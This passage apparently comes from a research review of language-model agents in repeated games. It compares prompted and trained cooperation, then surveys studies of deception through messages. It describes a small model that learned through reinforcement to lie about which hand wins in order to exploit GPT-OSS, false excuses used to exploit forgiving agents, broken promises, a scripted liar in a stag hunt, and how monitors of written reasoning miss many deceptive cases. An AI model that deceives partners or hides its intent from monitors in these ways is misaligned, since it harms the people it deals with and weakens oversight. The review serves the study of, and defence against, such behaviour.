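Reversing only the rows or only the columns of the table made little difference, but when the researchers reversed both, the selfish agents chose cooperation about as often as they had chosen defection before.

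The agents played much the same when the prompt was reworded to describe the payoffs in sentences and call the partner a friend. When the game became a story, without numbers, about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices moved closer to random, though the morally trained agents still leaned towards cleaning. Choices were also near-random when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma but didn't say which label meant cooperation, which was reasonable because the agents had no way to know.

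Training also affected answers to prompts without payoffs. When the prompt mentioned a game and asked for action3 or action4, most agents gave one of these labels more than 80% of the time, and the penalty-trained agent strongly favoured action3. This preference can't reflect a moral judgment, since neither label had a stated meaning.

The penalty-trained agent's choice in the games depended on what its partner had just done, so it had not simply learned to prefer one label. But it seems to have identified cooperation by the label's number or position instead of working it out from the payoffs. The conditional rule it learned therefore matches the norm only while the labels keep their usual meaning.

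All of this evidence comes from one 2-billion-parameter model. The untrained version rarely gave a usable answer, even when the prompt described the moral norm, so Tennant and colleagues couldn't show whether training made the behaviour more consistent than prompting would have.

### How the two kinds of brittleness differ

Prompted agents can stop reciprocating when a sentence about winning is added, the labels change or the payoffs are rescaled. Yet some keep forgiving as before when the match is shorter or cooperating means giving up more. The trained agents' rules stayed the same under large changes in payoffs, including changes that should have altered them, but failed when familiar labels took on new meanings.

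The trained agents resisted at least one instruction that changed a prompted agent's behaviour. Tennant and colleagues asked the penalty-trained agent for the choice that would achieve the highest possible score, and it still returned cooperation. A similar request made Claude Sonnet 4 defect in every answer. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the trained agent had seen that request throughout its training and had learned to return cooperation despite it. An unfamiliar instruction to exploit the partner would be a better test.

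The remedies also differ between prompted and trained agents. A company can keep a prompted agent's wording and number format fixed, but it has to repeat its tests whenever it edits the instructions or changes the model. A developer who trains an agent can vary the payoffs, the order of the table and which label means cooperation. The agent could then no longer earn the reward by always choosing the same label, and would have to read the payoffs to find the cooperative option. Varying the chance of another round might also teach it when to be less forgiving, provided the training reward includes later rounds.

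Such training might still fail on some models, as Advantage Alignment did on Olmo. Piche and colleagues' trained agents have faced unfamiliar partners, including new learners, but only in the games and with the prompts used in training. *CoopEval* would be suitable for testing agents with both new partners and new games, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest studying fine-tuned agents in future work.

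## Exploiting reciprocity through messages

Tit-for-tat and the other strategies described so far respond only to moves. When players can also send messages, an agent may respond to what its partner says it did or will do. Such an agent can't be described by five numbers, because its chance of cooperating after each outcome may differ for every message it could receive. The messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything, so the partner can send whichever message works best.

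An agent can detect a false promise when the partner's next move contradicts it. It may never detect a false claim about a private fact, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. When a partner gives a false excuse for defecting, the agent can see the defection but usually can't check the cause.

### What a false excuse is worth

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but forgives any defection that its partner explains and promises not to repeat. The partner defects every other round and blames a failed payment each time.

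| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | Promise | Promise | Excuse and promise | Promise | Excuse and promise | Promise | |
| Partner's move | C | D | C | D | C | D | |
| Agent's move | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| Partner's points | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| Agent's points | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Both would have scored 18 by cooperating throughout, so the partner gains 6 points and the agent loses 9. In a long match the partner averages 4 points a round this way. Without the excuses, tit-for-tat would retaliate after each defection, and the partner would average only 2.5 points a round.

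The agent can safely accept the most persuasive excuse its partner can find at most a third of the time, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat. An agent that never forgives an unexplained defection but accepts 60% of excuses would look strict in a test without messages, but a partner that can send excuses would gain 2 points from each defection and lose only 1.2 on average to retaliation. Accepting only one excuse per match would cap the partner's total gain at 2 points, and cooperation could still survive one real accident.

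The apology experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues show that an agent's explanation may be a poor guide to the next move. Agents had to give a reason for each apology. When an agent had exploited its partner and chose "repair trust" as the reason, both players cooperated next in about 74% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 23% for Mistral Large 3. Some mismatches between words and moves look more like confusion than deceit. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. The reported cooperation rates combine first and repeated apologies, so they don't show whether an excuse works less well the second time.

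### How a small model learned to mislead larger ones

Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game that Piche and colleagues designed, makes players depend on each other's messages. The two players always hold different hands, and each sees only its own. A player with rock can't tell whether a coin is worth 10 points or 1 to it until it learns whether the other player has scissors or paper. The players take turns sending the first message. Before the next round, the game reveals both hands and both requests, so each player can see whether the other lied.

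The Qwen agent that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B did so partly by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS, running at low reasoning effort, accepted this. In the published example, its reasoning covered arithmetic but not whether its partner might be deceiving it. It could have rejected the claim without trusting anyone, because it is common knowledge that rock beats scissors.

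The lie hurts the partner much more than it helps the learner. If both players would otherwise have asked for all the coins, and the lie persuades the partner to ask for none, the learner gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. Because the learner is trained only on its own points, the partner's loss does not reduce its reward.

The researchers averaged the GPT-OSS result over three runs. They also trained an agent against GPT-5 Nano at low reasoning effort. After about 150 training steps, the agent began to exploit GPT-5 Nano with the same false claim about which hand wins. The researchers ran this experiment only once because they had limited access to the model.

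Agents trained to maximize their own points against copies of themselves had told the truth about their hands, probably because a greedy copy asks for all the coins whatever it hears, so lying to it gains nothing. Lying helped an agent only when its partner's request depended on the messages.

### Misleading claims that don't pay

Models also mislead without such training, though less profitably. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents haggle over groceries. Each buyer had a highest acceptable price and each seller a lowest one, and in some conditions only one side knew both limits. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even at its own expense), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

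All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the informed side, mostly because they made misleading claims. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller could have accepted $1.29 but called $1.95, 51% more, a fair price. The uninformed side was somewhat too trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 4 meant complete trust.

Even so, the informed side did worse, the reverse of what game theory predicts. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits and the buyer didn't, the seller got 29% of the available gains and the buyer 70%. The informed agents made concessions in response to opening offers from counterparts that didn't know how much room there was to negotiate, and their misleading claims didn't make up for the loss. After reinforcement learning on their own profits, agents negotiated better deals and became less honest, which is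 consistent with the Trust-and-Split results.

### Promises broken in a single round

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. Nine models played six one-round games in groups of three to five. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

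Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. The second rate is a better measure of willingness to exploit.

Even the lower figure may overstate how readily models would break promises of their own. The researchers wrote the announcements, told the models to maximise their payout and ended each game after one round, so a broken promise had no later consequences. A model could reasonably have treated the announcement as irrelevant. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases contained little or no acknowledgement that the model was breaking a promise. A monitor that searches written reasoning for signs of intent to deceive would therefore miss many of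 these cases.

Models that write their own messages also misstate their moves, and many do so more often when it can help them. Taylor and Bergen (2025, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*) tested 18 models in one-round games, including a purely competitive one. In that game, 11 of the 18 misstated their move more often when the message reached the other player before that player chose a move than when it arrived afterward.

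### Planned deception over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke them in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but broke them 61.9% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. Where broken announcements were most common, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. These plans are also generated text, so they may not show what determined the move.

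The clearest case of exploitation occurred in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner has a net benefit of $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one, but any one diner gains an extra $3.80 by switching to the expensive dish.

Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game and earned $2.00 each. Groups of five Llama agents broke 98.4% and earned $2.99 each, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. A high rate of broken announcements can therefore occur with either mutual defection or almost full cooperation.

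A Llama agent did badly when it was the only Llama agent in its group. It averaged $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned $2.37 each, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned $2.62 each. These figures match the payoffs if the others always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama could have earned $2 a round by always ordering the expensive dish.

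Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. One result supports this. When Llama heard all the others' announcements before making its own, its average among GPT-5.2 agents fell to $0.23, which implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about 47% of rounds. But the all-Llama groups had ordered the cheap dish after hearing one another announce the expensive one, so Llama may simply be inclined to order the cheap dish. Every condition included announcements, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

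### Cooperation that continues after betrayal

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, placed a scripted liar with three language models in a five-round stag hunt. Before each round, every player broadcast one word. If all four then hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3. The liar always said "stag" and then hunted hare.

The models hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after seeing the betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.42 points a round, about what they would have earned by hunting stag only in the first round. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.45, which means they hunted stag in about 85% of rounds, although it never earned them any points.

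The second pair sometimes noticed the betrayal. In the fifth round of one match, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that a player had consistently hunted hare, but then that the repeated cooperative words might show growing trust. GPT-4o was less predictable. It switched permanently to hare in every trial with groups of four, but in fewer than half of trials with groups of five or six.

Lying did not benefit the liar, which earned 3 points a round when it would have earned 10 under full cooperation. A liar that hunted hare only half the time earned 2.64 points, more than the others' 2.37, but groups without a scripted player averaged 8.0. The experiment shows that a false signal can do lasting damage, which would matter if a rival wanted the group to fail, but it doesn't show that a self-interested partner would want to send one.

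### What honest messages contribute

An agent could avoid all these risks by ignoring messages, but it could also miss out on cooperation. In an earlier experiment that El Mir and colleagues built on, letting players broadcast a single word raised cooperation in the four-player stag hunt from 0% to 96.7%.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that messages also helped in repeated two-player games. They ran 19,200 ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with four small open models. In half of the matches, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round.

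Some of this improvement came from correcting very odd play. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move in every round in 91.5% of its records, even in a game where one option was always better. The messages' content explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replayed fixed histories to Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points.

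Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in 5, all 5 of which had a social or team framing. None of the matches included a partner scripted to lie, so the study measures the effect of messages when nobody sets out to abuse them.

### Checking words against moves

A simple defence would be for the agent to believe a promise only if the partner kept its last one. After a broken promise, the agent would ignore messages and play tit-for-tat until the partner had cooperated for several rounds. A partner that broke a promise would then gain 2 points but lose 3 in the next round.

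Researchers have tested weaker versions of this idea, in which the agent sees the record but doesn't have to act on it. In *When Agents Lie*, agents saw everyone's announcements and moves after each round and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The program put those ratings into the next prompt, yet the lone Llama agent kept losing through all ten rounds. The agents that kept hunting stag could also see the full record.

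Trust ratings can also be high for agents that defect. When a Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 agents, both models soon began announcing truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other rose to about 4, although they were still defecting. An agent that cooperated with any partner rated 4 would have lost money to both.

A program outside the model could compare each promise with the move that followed and enforce the rule, but none of these experiments included one. Shi and colleagues name promise tracking and penalties for inconsistency as future work. In Trust-and-Split, a few lines of code could also have checked which hand won and blocked the false claim that fooled GPT-OSS.

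Private facts are harder to check. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) tested a small separate model that flags sellers' deceptive statements during negotiations. The paper reports between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. The monitor was tested on bargaining in which the seller knows something damaging about the goods, and it may work less well on promises in a repeated game.

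### More reasoning, and warnings

Piche and colleagues ran GPT-OSS only at low reasoning effort, so it might have caught the lie with more reasoning. Other results suggest that reasoning alone may not be enough. The agents in the stag hunt wrote out their reasoning before every move, and some still concluded that they should trust the liar. In the haggling experiment, the models that reasoned at length were about as credulous as those that didn't.

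Reasoning can also make the partner lie more often. Taylor and Bergen found that two reasoning models, Magistral Small and Qwen 3 30B Thinking, misstated their moves considerably more often in the competitive game than similar models without reasoning training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since reasoning models usually go through more training overall.

A general warning to be suspicious can damage cooperation among honest agents. In another part of El Mir and colleagues' study, with no liar present, each agent could see the words of only two of the other three players. When agents were told this and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, they hunted stag 35% of the time. They hunted stag every time when the prompt concealed the restriction, but that prompt also left out the number of players, which may account for some of the difference.

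### Training against deception

Developers can try to make their own agents more honest. Adding the reminder that "lying is morally wrong" reduced misstatements in 8 of the 18 models that Taylor and Bergen tested. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo but had little effect on Llama 3 70B. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Neither approach protects an agent from a partner that someone else controls.

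The best evidence that agents can defend themselves against deceptive messages comes from the Advantage Alignment agents, which new learners failed to outscore in Trust-and-Split. Those learners could send any message, including the false claim that worked on GPT-OSS. But the agents had trained with copies of themselves, and Piche and colleagues didn't deliberately expose them to liars. The agents may resist deception because they punish greedy requests after the fact, without being any better at recognising a lie.

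Two further experiments would help settle this. One would pit the Advantage Alignment agent against the learner already trained to deceive GPT-OSS, and record whether the agent rejects the false claim in the first round or only retaliates afterwards. The other would train GPT-OSS itself against that learner, with honest partners mixed in, and check whether it still cooperates with the honest partners.
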